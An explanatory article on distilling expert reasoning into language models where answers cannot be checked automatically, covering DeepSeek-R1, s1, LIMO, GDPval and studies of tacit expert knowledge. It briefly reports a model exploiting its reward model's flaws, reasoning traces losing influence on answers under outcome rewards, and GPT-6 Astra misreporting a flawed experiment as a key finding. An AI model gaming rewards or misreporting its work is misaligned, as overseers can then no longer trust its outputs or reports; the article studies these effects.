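# Training AI on expert reasoning in domains without automatic answer checking

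## What is expert-reasoning distillation, and why did it begin with mathematics and code?

Expert-reasoning distillation means training a language model on records of how experts reach their judgements, so that it reasons similarly about new cases. A record might be a physician's written reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis, or an editor's notes on why one paragraph works and another doesn't. The term "distillation" comes from machine learning. Manning's *Distilling reasoning models for efficient reasoning*, a textbook chapter, defines it as training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, usually including the reasoning as well as the answers. In expert-reasoning distillation, the teacher is normally a person.

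Expert-reasoning distillation began in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A computer usually can't do this in medicine, law, investment, policy or writing, so teaching a model to reason in those fields requires a substitute for the check. What the substitute must do depends on how models learn.

### How a model learns to reason

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. Developers then shape the model with two main methods.

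Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Developers collect inputs together with the outputs they want, and training makes those outputs more probable. The model ends up about as good as its examples and also learns their mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs rather than copying examples. Each output is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and code, the score can come from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is right by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the submitted code against a set of tests. Where no such program exists, developers usually train a reward model, a second neural network that learns from many comparisons between responses to predict which one a judge would prefer. Its score estimates what a judge would think of a response, without establishing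 whether the answer is right.

Both methods can use reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a six-billion-parameter model on traces for multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. The model scored 72.5%, which was 12.5 points higher than when it was trained to answer directly, and roughly level with a model thirty times its size. People wrote only a handful of example traces to start the process. The model wrote the rest, and a check on the answers determined which traces to use.

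### Sample, check, keep

Suppose a competition question has the answer 113, and the model attempts it 16 times. Three of its reasoning traces end in 113. A program compares each trace's final answer with the answer key, keeps those three and discards the other 13. The developers do the same for many thousands of problems, then fine-tune the model on the traces they kept. They can then repeat the process with the improved model.

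No mathematician has read any of these 16 solutions. Without the answer key, someone competent would have had to read them all and decide which were good enough to train on. People supplied the question and its answer, but only once, and the same key can be used to grade 16,000 attempts with no further human work.

This recipe is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) points out that it discards everything the model might have learned from wrong attempts. A problem the model never solves yields no examples. To get examples from such problems, Zelikman's team showed the model the correct answer and asked it to reason towards that answer. They also stated the procedure's underlying assumption, that traces ending in right answers are better traces.

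That assumption is only partly safe, because the verifier checks only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short at successive points to see whether the model's answer would change. If it doesn't, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. During reinforcement learning with a verifier, that effect shrank in 19 of 40 tasks. The models were small and many of the tasks were puzzles that need little reasoning, so the result may not generalize. Brief fine-tuning on good traces beforehand helped, which is some evidence that models learn something from examples of sound reasoning that they don't learn from answer checking.

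Reinforcement learning can use the same 16 attempts without throwing any away. The best-documented case is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a method that scores each attempt against the others on the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

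Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, leaving aside a small extra reward for format), and $G$ is the number of attempts, which for DeepSeek was also 16. The "advantage" $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If three of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each wrong one about −0.5. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

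DeepSeek first ran this on a base model with no human reasoning to imitate. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company then built R1 itself in several stages, one of which used sample-and-keep again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer technical report, says this stage produced about 600,000 reasoning traces, all kept because their answers were correct. When DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on these traces and some 200,000 general examples, they became strong reasoners without any reinforcement learning of their own.

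Others quickly copied the pipeline, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) calls distillation from strong teachers the standard way to train capable small models. Developers still filter the traces. For example, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, reports keeping a trace only if its answer passes the verifier and a second model finds the reasoning coherent.

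The field started with mathematics and code because checking answers there takes almost no effort. Even within mathematics, this is true only of some problems. DeepSeek's training questions included contest problems with numerical answers but left out proofs, even those from the same olympiad, because it is hard to determine automatically whether a proof is correct.

### Two kinds of expert

Researchers use the word "expert" for two quite different teachers, and the difference matters more once the answer key is gone.

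One source of reasoning traces is a stronger model, which can write a million of them at modest cost in a form that a student model readily absorbs. It passes on skills it already has, including working habits such as checking an intermediate result or backing out of a dead end. It cannot help with problems it cannot solve, and in a field without a verifier, its mistakes go into the training data. The best-performing model is also not always the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) got better student models from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scores higher on the relevant tests. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a setting in which a model learned more from its own traces than from R1's.

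The other source is a person, whose reasoning must first be written down. People can supply what no model yet has, such as a solution to a problem that every model fails to solve, or the reasons a particular hospital or fund works the way it does. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) sought out such cases in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. They used 417 contest problems that their model had failed in 32 attempts each, and 669 olympiad proofs by a coach of the US team, to improve models that ordinary verifier-based training could not help. This took some work, because human solutions skip steps that a model needs and copying them directly made the models worse. Human solutions are also far more expensive, and the paper cites a figure of more than $1,000 for a single expert solution.

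DeepSeek's researchers had argued against human demonstrations on principle. They held that a model that imitates people cannot surpass them, and that written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that make reasoning work. Their own results support this view where a verifier exists, because it will reward a method nobody has thought of. Without a verifier, there is no reliable way to tell whether the model has improved on the people it imitates, so the objection is much weaker.

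### The hope that a thousand examples would do

If expert examples cost that much, the number required becomes pressing. For a while it looked as though the number might be small.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They picked three-quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. From this the team drew the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning merely teaches it which style to answer in. They acknowledged that such examples take a great deal of mental effort to write and that the model was less robust than commercial products.

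Early in 2025, two groups applied the idea to reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each, and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Making the model reason for longer before answering raised it to 56.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 57.1% with 817 examples, which outperformed a set of 114,000 on the same base model.

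Those results suggested that a law firm could supply enough good examples to train a model, since a thousand might do, but the same papers gave reasons for caution. Gemini wrote all of the s1 traces, and models wrote many of LIMO's. Ye and colleagues also sifted tens of millions of problems to find their 817 and used an answer check to filter the solutions, so the small set depended on a great deal of automatic verification. When they trained an older model of the same size, with less mathematics in its pretraining, on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0%, which indicates that the examples drew out knowledge a model already had and could not supply what was missing.

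A thousand examples also fell short of what a large set could do. A DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same contest, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 could ever match that. Guha and colleagues then ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on how to build such data and scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples (850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026)). When used to train the same seven-billion-parameter base model, their data produced better results than both LIMO and an improved version of s1. Over four generations of their project and its forerunner, the sets grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million, and scores on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 69.0%. The recipe also improved over those generations, so the gain can't be attributed to size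 alone.

Some papers still support using small training sets. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports strong results from 800 examples and finds that adding more often harms performance outside the subject being taught. In *Hint Tuning*, gains levelled off after about 1,000 examples for a model that had already learned from R1's traces. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) finds that variety in the kinds of reasoning step matters more than variety of topic, and that harder questions make better training examples. These results fit together reasonably well if a small set is enough to bring out an ability the model already has, while a model that lacks the ability needs far more examples. None of these mathematical experiments can settle whether today's models have already acquired, say, a good investor's judgement from pretraining.

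### What the verifier did

In all this work the answer key did three jobs, and in other fields something else has to do each of them.

Automatic checking was also used to filter examples. This may be the easiest use to do without, at least when the teacher is a strong model. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and none made a significant difference, and a grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 traces correct. But the usual teacher in Guha's experiments was R1, which had itself been trained with a verifier, so much of the quality control had happened before R1 wrote any traces.

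Automatic checking also made it possible to reward far more attempts than a human panel could grade. DeepSeek's first run had 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than five million graded answers. For writing and other open-ended requests, the company used reward models instead, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit the reward model's flaws. Rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria that experts can write for a judge model to apply, are one attempt at a reward that is harder to exploit.

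Automatic checking also let researchers measure progress. Guha's thousand experiments were useful only because each ended in a test score that the team could trust, and choosing between two training recipes for legal advice would require a comparable measure. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) illustrates what can happen without one. It compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. GPT-4o, acting as judge, more often preferred the LIMA-style model's responses to mathematics questions, even though that model got a significant number of them wrong. The answer key exposed the error. If a judge with the same weakness graded legal advice, it could pick the worse model, and the scores would not reveal the mistake.

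## Which domains need judgement that no program can check?

Much of medicine, law, finance and policy depends on judgement that no program can check. For example, doctors often have to decide whether to give a blood thinner to an elderly patient with an irregular heartbeat who keeps falling. A program can check nearly every fact that goes into this decision, but it can't check the decision itself.

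### A patient who falls

Suppose the patient is a man of 83 with atrial fibrillation, a common disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Blood can pool and clot in a heart that beats this way, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. A blood thinner makes a stroke much less likely, but it also makes bleeding more likely and harder to stop, and a man who often falls may hit his head. His doctor has at least five things to consider:

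- his risk of stroke, which rises with age, high blood pressure, diabetes and any earlier stroke
- his risk of bleeding, which depends on earlier bleeds and perhaps on the falls
- his kidney function, because the kidneys help to clear several of these drugs from the body
- his other drugs, since aspirin and ibuprofen also promote bleeding
- his own wishes, because some people fear a disabling stroke above everything and others would rather not take the drug.

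A program could look up the kidney results, calculate a standard stroke-risk score and flag the ibuprofen. Suppose it does all this correctly, and the figures (invented here, but not far-fetched) are as follows. Out of 100 such patients, 5 will have a stroke each year without treatment. The drug would prevent 3 of those strokes and cause 2 extra serious bleeds. Treatment then does more good than harm if

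$$3 \times \text{harm of a stroke} > 2 \times \text{harm of a serious bleed}$$

The doctor should therefore prescribe the drug unless a bleed is more than one and a half times as bad as a stroke. The doctor can't look up that ratio in a database, because it depends partly on what this man would find hardest to live with. The figure of 2 extra bleeds is also uncertain, because it describes average patients and the doctor has to estimate how much this man's falls add to it. If they double it to 4, the doctor should withhold the drug if a bleed is more than three-quarters as bad as a stroke. Two good doctors who agree on every fact in the man's file could therefore make different decisions.

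A program could do this sum too, but someone would first have to use judgement to choose the ratio and the allowance for falls. The patient's outcome doesn't show whether the decision was right either. Even without the drug, 95 out of 100 such patients get through the year without a stroke, so a doctor who was wrong to withhold it would usually appear to have been right.

### Four reasons why checking fails

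Automatic checking fails for four different reasons, and each leaves a developer with a different problem.

Sometimes there are too many good answers to list in an answer key. For example, when a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, the teacher might draw a diagram, ask whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2, or have the pupil explain the method. A program that compared the teacher's reply with a stored model answer would reject most of the good ones. This is the mildest of the problems, because an experienced teacher can still tell good replies from bad.

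In other fields, outcomes provide some evidence of whether a judgement was right, but they come too late or are too muddled to train on. An analyst recommends a company's shares and they rise by 30% over three years. The analyst may have understood the business, or the whole market may have risen. Statisticians call such a result confounded, meaning that several causes contributed and nobody can easily separate them. Having more cases helps because much of the luck averages out. A trading strategy that makes thousands of bets a week is therefore far easier to check than advice to hold one company for ten years.

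Experts may also disagree about the standard to apply. One reviewer wants a journal to reject a paper because the result is unsurprising, while another wants the journal to accept it because the experiment is careful. They may agree on every fact about the paper but disagree about what deserves publication. Anyone who trains a model on their verdicts has to decide whose standard the model should learn.

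The last difficulty is that some questions have no agreed method for finding the answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call these "conceptual questions". They define them roughly as questions that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy qualifies, including ethics and the nature of free will. Whether a chemical can cause cancer is not a conceptual question, even if the answer is hard to find, because scientists broadly agree on how to investigate it. This difficulty differs from a dispute over standards, because the two reviewers could apply a standard to the paper once they agreed on one, whereas philosophers who all want the truth about free will have no accepted procedure for reaching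 it.

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes many questions whose answers no program can check. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal methods can't easily evaluate. One of his examples is manipulation. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a much less clear case. A highly capable AI would face stranger cases than either, some of them too complicated for people to follow. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept to new cases, only ways that people would or wouldn't endorse on reflection. If so, even a perfect verifier could check answers only against human judgement.

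### Most work is a mixture

These difficulties rarely affect a whole job. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her apartment in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale were delayed. A program could check the answer about the two dates. It could also check for the deadline, but only if a tax professional had already thought to include it in the checks.

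Even conceptual questions have checkable parts. In an example from Cooper's team, a proof can show whether a set of requirements for a voting rule is self-contradictory, but which requirements the rule ought to meet is a conceptual question.

Nobody has a good measurement of how much professional work needs human judgement and how much a program can check. In *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, Pareto, a company that supplies expert data to AI developers, estimates that roughly 90% depends on judgement, and that even in mathematics and code only about 20% of an expert's routine work is checkable. These are loose averages over the company's own projects, and it has an interest in showing that most work needs judgement. More usefully, Pareto describes what happens when developers insist on checkable tasks. Task writers add formatting rules and restrictions until a program or a strict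 checklist can grade the answer, which removes the decisions that called for an expert. In the case of the man who falls, "Does his kidney function permit the standard dose?" is easy to grade, but the expert no longer has to decide whether he should have the drug.

Nine kinds of professional work, roughly from the most checkable to the least, compare as follows:

| Work | Example task | What a program can check | Why the rest is hard to check |
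|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical management | Decide whether the man who falls should take a blood thinner | Test results, dose, drug interactions | The outcome of one case proves little |
| Legal advice | Tell a small firm whether to settle a contract dispute | Whether the cited cases exist; filing deadlines | Several strategies are defensible, and the firm can try only one |
| Investment research | Recommend whether a pension fund should buy a chipmaker's shares | Company figures, arithmetic | The result takes years and depends partly on luck |
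| Teaching | Reply to the pupil who got 2/5 | Whether the mathematics is right | Many replies would work |
| Public policy | Advise a city on charging drivers to enter the centre | Traffic counts, revenue sums | Nobody sees the same city without the charge, and experts weigh its costs and benefits differently |
| Peer review | Recommend whether a journal should publish a paper | Statistics, references | Reviewers dispute what merits publication |
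| Creative writing | Write the last paragraph of a short story | Length, spelling | Many endings would work, and editors dispute what is good |
| Alignment research | Judge whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones | Results of experiments on today's models | Researchers have no agreed way to settle this in advance |
| Philosophy | Assess an argument that people lack free will | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Philosophers have no agreed way to settle whether the premises are true |

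The order is debatable because tasks within one field can differ as much as the fields do. Medicine, for example, has plenty of diagnostic questions with known answers. Even on those questions, a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) cites a diagnostic model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

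Their survey also roughly shows where researchers have built reasoning models so far. It scores 28 disciplines from 0 to 3 by counting the papers that introduced new methods, training data, models or tests. For evaluation resources, the physical sciences and engineering average 2.32 and the social sciences and humanities 1.6. The survey found no dedicated reasoning models in history, the arts, or the group of disciplines that includes education. This fits the idea that researchers build more reasoning models in fields where answers are easier to check, but the survey attributes the leading fields' advantage to their strong computing traditions and abundant digital data.

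### How well current models do professional work

Professionals can grade work that a program can't, though slowly. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned work from their own careers into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar product. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked a model's product against a human expert's without being told which was which.

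Each comparison took more than an hour. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, testing one model required nearly 2,000 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of professional time. Graders this slow could not supply the millions of scores that a training run like DeepSeek's needs.

Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, while choosing at random between two products would produce about 50% agreement. Members of the same profession therefore often disagree about which piece of work is better, even when the brief is clear. OpenAI also trained a judge model, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is close to the rate between experts, but the company doesn't consider the model a full substitute for them.

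The best model in the original 2025 GDPval test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reports much higher rates of wins or ties for newer models, with 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it announced the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October report by the news site EconoTimes (2026).

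Newer results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which a judge model compares the products of different AI models. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 254 points means winning

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-254/400}} \approx 81\%$$

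of match-ups, so the newer model was well ahead of one that had already matched or beaten professionals most of the time. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, which makes the three practically level. Ratings like these rank models against one another and don't by themselves establish how any of them compares with a person.

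GDPval's tasks leave out parts of professional work, so the 84.9% doesn't show that models can now do most of it. The research institute Epoch AI describes the tasks as "well-specified", whereas in most jobs, working out what the task is takes a good part of the effort. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. They also left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (what people can do but can't fully put into words) or communication with other people. This excludes much of what the doctor does for the man who falls, such as finding out what he wants.

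Scores are usually lower when a model has to meet a fixed standard instead of outdoing a competitor. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, uses 1,275 criteria written by experts for 100 documents. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Under this rule, with 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would get full marks on only about a third of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. On APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the top score is 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor built the test and supplies experts to AI developers.

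At the other extreme, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported in November that the best model scored just 12% on its tasks, which came from 11 fields including finance, law and alignment. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month. The set has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per field, which is too few to compare fields such as law and finance precisely. Leading models of the same year thus score anywhere from 12% to 85% on professional work, and much of that range must come from how people chose and graded the tasks.

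Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standard they would expect of an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that involve judgement. This pattern is only suggestive, because one small organization was grading its own kind of work.

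In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed the 22% figure, but it took someone who knew how such experiments go wrong to recognize that the missing answers came from a flaw in the set-up.

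## Why can experts not simply write down how they think?

Experts who explain their work leave out many of the steps, usually without noticing, and some of the reasons they give aren't the ones they acted on. This limits the simplest way to collect expert reasoning, which is to ask for it. For example, a doctor who decided against a blood thinner could write a page explaining why, and a developer could fine-tune a model on a thousand such pages.

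The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the difficulty in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. In a clinic, such tacit knowledge might be a doctor's sense that a patient walking in is frailer than his medical records show.

### Steps that practice hides

A medical student working through the case of the man who falls has to go item by item, from stroke risk to kidneys to other drugs, while a doctor who has made the same decision hundreds of times does much of this at once. The usual explanation, given in *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001), is that a beginner's slow, deliberate steps leave a memory that the beginner can inspect and describe. With practice the steps become automatic and leave less of a memory, so experts have less to report.

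Some writers call this loss of awareness the "expert blind spot". Zou and Xu use the term in *BC Protocol* (2026) and trace the idea to Nathan and Petrosino. The research behind the phrase, however, was mainly about how experts misjudge what beginners find difficult. Nathan's team describe a study in which 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems by difficulty. High-school teachers expected algebra story problems to be hardest, because a student would first have to turn the story into an equation. But ninth-graders solved more than half of the problems put in words and fewer than 30% of the equations. The high-school teachers' rankings bore no relation to the students' results, while middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, ranked the problems quite accurately. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), Nathan and Petrosino found a similar pattern among 48 trainee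 teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

If an expert leaves out a step because it seems too obvious, people collecting training data can recover it by asking. But asking may not help if the expert no longer notices taking the step.

### How much surgeons leave out

Surgical educators have measured these omissions, because trainees learn much of their craft by listening to a senior surgeon explain an operation. Their main tool is cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the decisions behind a skilled performance, usually by interview. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with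 a flexible camera. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed the surgeons and listed the essential steps and decisions, such as whether the bowel is clean enough and how hard one can push without causing harm. While teaching, the three surgeons had described only 43%, 38% and 25% of the decisions.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) also measured how much questioning adds. Three surgeons filmed teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway, left out 73% of the decision steps on average. When they later described the procedure from memory in an interview, they covered an average of 20 of its 46 steps. An interviewer's prompts raised this to 31, recovering about 40% of the missing steps. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional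 Descriptions of Procedures* compared ways of getting surgeons to describe how they insert a shunt into the main artery of the thigh, and cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70% more complete.

The recovered steps seem to help learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two versions of a cricothyrotomy class. Those who learned from material based on interviews with six surgeons scored an average of 17.75 out of 19 when performing the procedure on a dummy, compared with 15.14 for the usual class. The two groups had different instructors, which may explain some of the gap.

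These studies are small, and their design limits what they can show about tacit knowledge. The checklists came from interviews, so they omit any step that no surgeon could describe. If a surgeon still missed a step after prompting, a colleague must have described it, and the surgeon may do that part differently rather than be unable to describe it.

### Reasons that sound right

A false reason is harder to catch than a missing step, which a careful reader might spot. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people's accounts of their own minds didn't match what had happened. In one, participants wrote essays arguing against their own opinions, and some came to agree with what they had written. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, these participants reported their new opinion.

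Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they may be working out what would plausibly cause it rather than remembering how they made it. Such explanations are right when the real cause is also the obvious one.

Suppose the doctor was swayed mainly by how unsteadily the man got up from his chair. If someone asks for the reasons a month later, the doctor may instead cite the man's age and his ibuprofen, which any textbook would mention. A model trained on that explanation would practise giving textbook reasons, which it had probably already learned in pretraining, and wouldn't learn to consider how the man stood up. A second doctor reviewing the explanation might well approve it, because the reasons are good.

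Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that much of the inaccuracy in people's reports comes from the questions they are asked. In their account, people can report what they are attending to at the time, but go wrong when asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. Questions about motives often have this effect, as do general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?", which can lead people to piece together a typical case from several half-remembered ones. Specific details are more trustworthy. If someone merely agrees that they broke a problem into parts, that is weak evidence that they did, but if they immediately describe a particular part that fits the rest of their solution, they probably did work that way.

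The two papers disagree less than their reputation suggests. Ericsson and Simon also accept that mental processes become automatic with repetition and leave little to report. Questions during the consultation would help if the doctor noticed the man's unsteadiness but would later have forgotten it. They would help much less if the doctor reacted to it without noticing. It is harder to say how often professionals give false reasons, because the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discuss at most length concern attitudes, fears and pain. A doctor who has deliberated over a case and taken notes may give considerably more accurate reasons.

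### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers first met these problems on a large scale with expert systems, programs they built from the 1970s to the 1990s to reproduce specialists' decisions. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did much to establish the field, identified its bottleneck as knowledge acquisition, the work of getting knowledge out of people and into the program.

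The rules themselves made this harder. An engineer might begin with "if the patient has atrial fibrillation and is over 75, recommend a blood thinner". The doctor then mentions earlier bleeds, failing kidneys and falls, and each needs an exception. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and 20 factors in more than a million. The engineer needs rules only for the combinations that change the answer, but the doctor has to identify those in advance and may not recognize one until meeting such a patient. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026), a proposal for preserving the knowledge of retiring energy workers, describes the early systems as brittle, expensive to maintain and dependent on continuous help from experts. Interviewing is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise.

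Developers don't have to translate expert interviews into formal rules for a language model, because they can train it on ordinary prose, including the expert's hesitations and exceptions. The model also has enough general knowledge that a doctor doesn't need to explain what kidneys do. But someone still has to get the expert to explain their reasoning.

Zou and Xu tried to measure how much a questioner helps an expert express their reasoning. The same expert in narrative fiction produced 20 pieces of reasoning alone and 20 in conversation with a questioner, and three judge models compared them. The conversations scored 4.80 for how natural the reasoning seemed, compared with 1.30 for the solo writing. The difference in completeness was not statistically significant, and the solo writing contained more information. Zou and Xu were themselves the questioner and the expert, and speech is bound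 to sound more like live thinking than an essay does. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that questioning brought out reasoning the expert would otherwise have omitted.

### Working backwards from what experts do

Researchers can also use language models to infer an expert's reasoning from what the expert does, instead of asking for an explanation. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

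Their data came from 700 real online conversations collected by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) for *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. In each, an American primary-school pupil makes a mistake, and the data include a novice tutor's reply and a better one by an experienced teacher. In one, a pupil says that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice calls it a good try and awards a point. The teacher suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

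Wang's team had also worked with four teachers for several months to find out how they chose their replies. Two of them met a researcher every week and discussed what they had noticed in each mistake, how they wanted to react and why. The other two checked the resulting three-step guide. The tutor decides what kind of error the pupil made, such as a guess or a careless slip, picks a strategy from a list, and identifies the purpose of that strategy. The guide improved GPT-4's replies, which human raters scored at 0.51 on average without it and 0.84 when GPT-4 worked through its steps. The teachers' own replies averaged 1.02.

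Cho's team gave a later model, GPT-4o, 320 of the conversations and asked it to work out the steps in the teachers' thinking. They then compared five conditions: no guide, the guide from Wang's interviews, and three guides written by GPT-4o. It wrote one guide without any conversations and two based on them, one with no set format and one with exactly three steps to match the interview guide.

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new conversations under each condition and also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second study, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each saw three example replies, and all but one group also saw a guide. Each person then replied to five pupils' mistakes. The researchers measured how far these replies fell short of the teachers' on usefulness and caring.

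| Guide | Study 1: GPT-4o's gain over having no guide, in points | Study 2: novices' shortfall against teachers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with teachers | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The free-form guide that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations beat the interview guide by 0.25 points in the first study and 0.52 in the second, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices using the free-form guide scored about as well as the teachers, although the margin of error is too wide to show that they were equal. The first study's results were similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview guide did better.

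The free-form guide's advantage was mainly in how caring the replies were. In the first study, it led by 0.45 points on caring and by 0.17 on usefulness, though the usefulness lead was not quite statistically significant. In the second, it led by 0.82 on caring and had no significant lead on usefulness. The free-form guide has the tutor begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the interview guide lists encouragement as one of many options. The teachers were evidently able to mention encouragement, so the layout of the guides may explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o was limited to three steps, its guide had no significant lead over the interview guide in either study.

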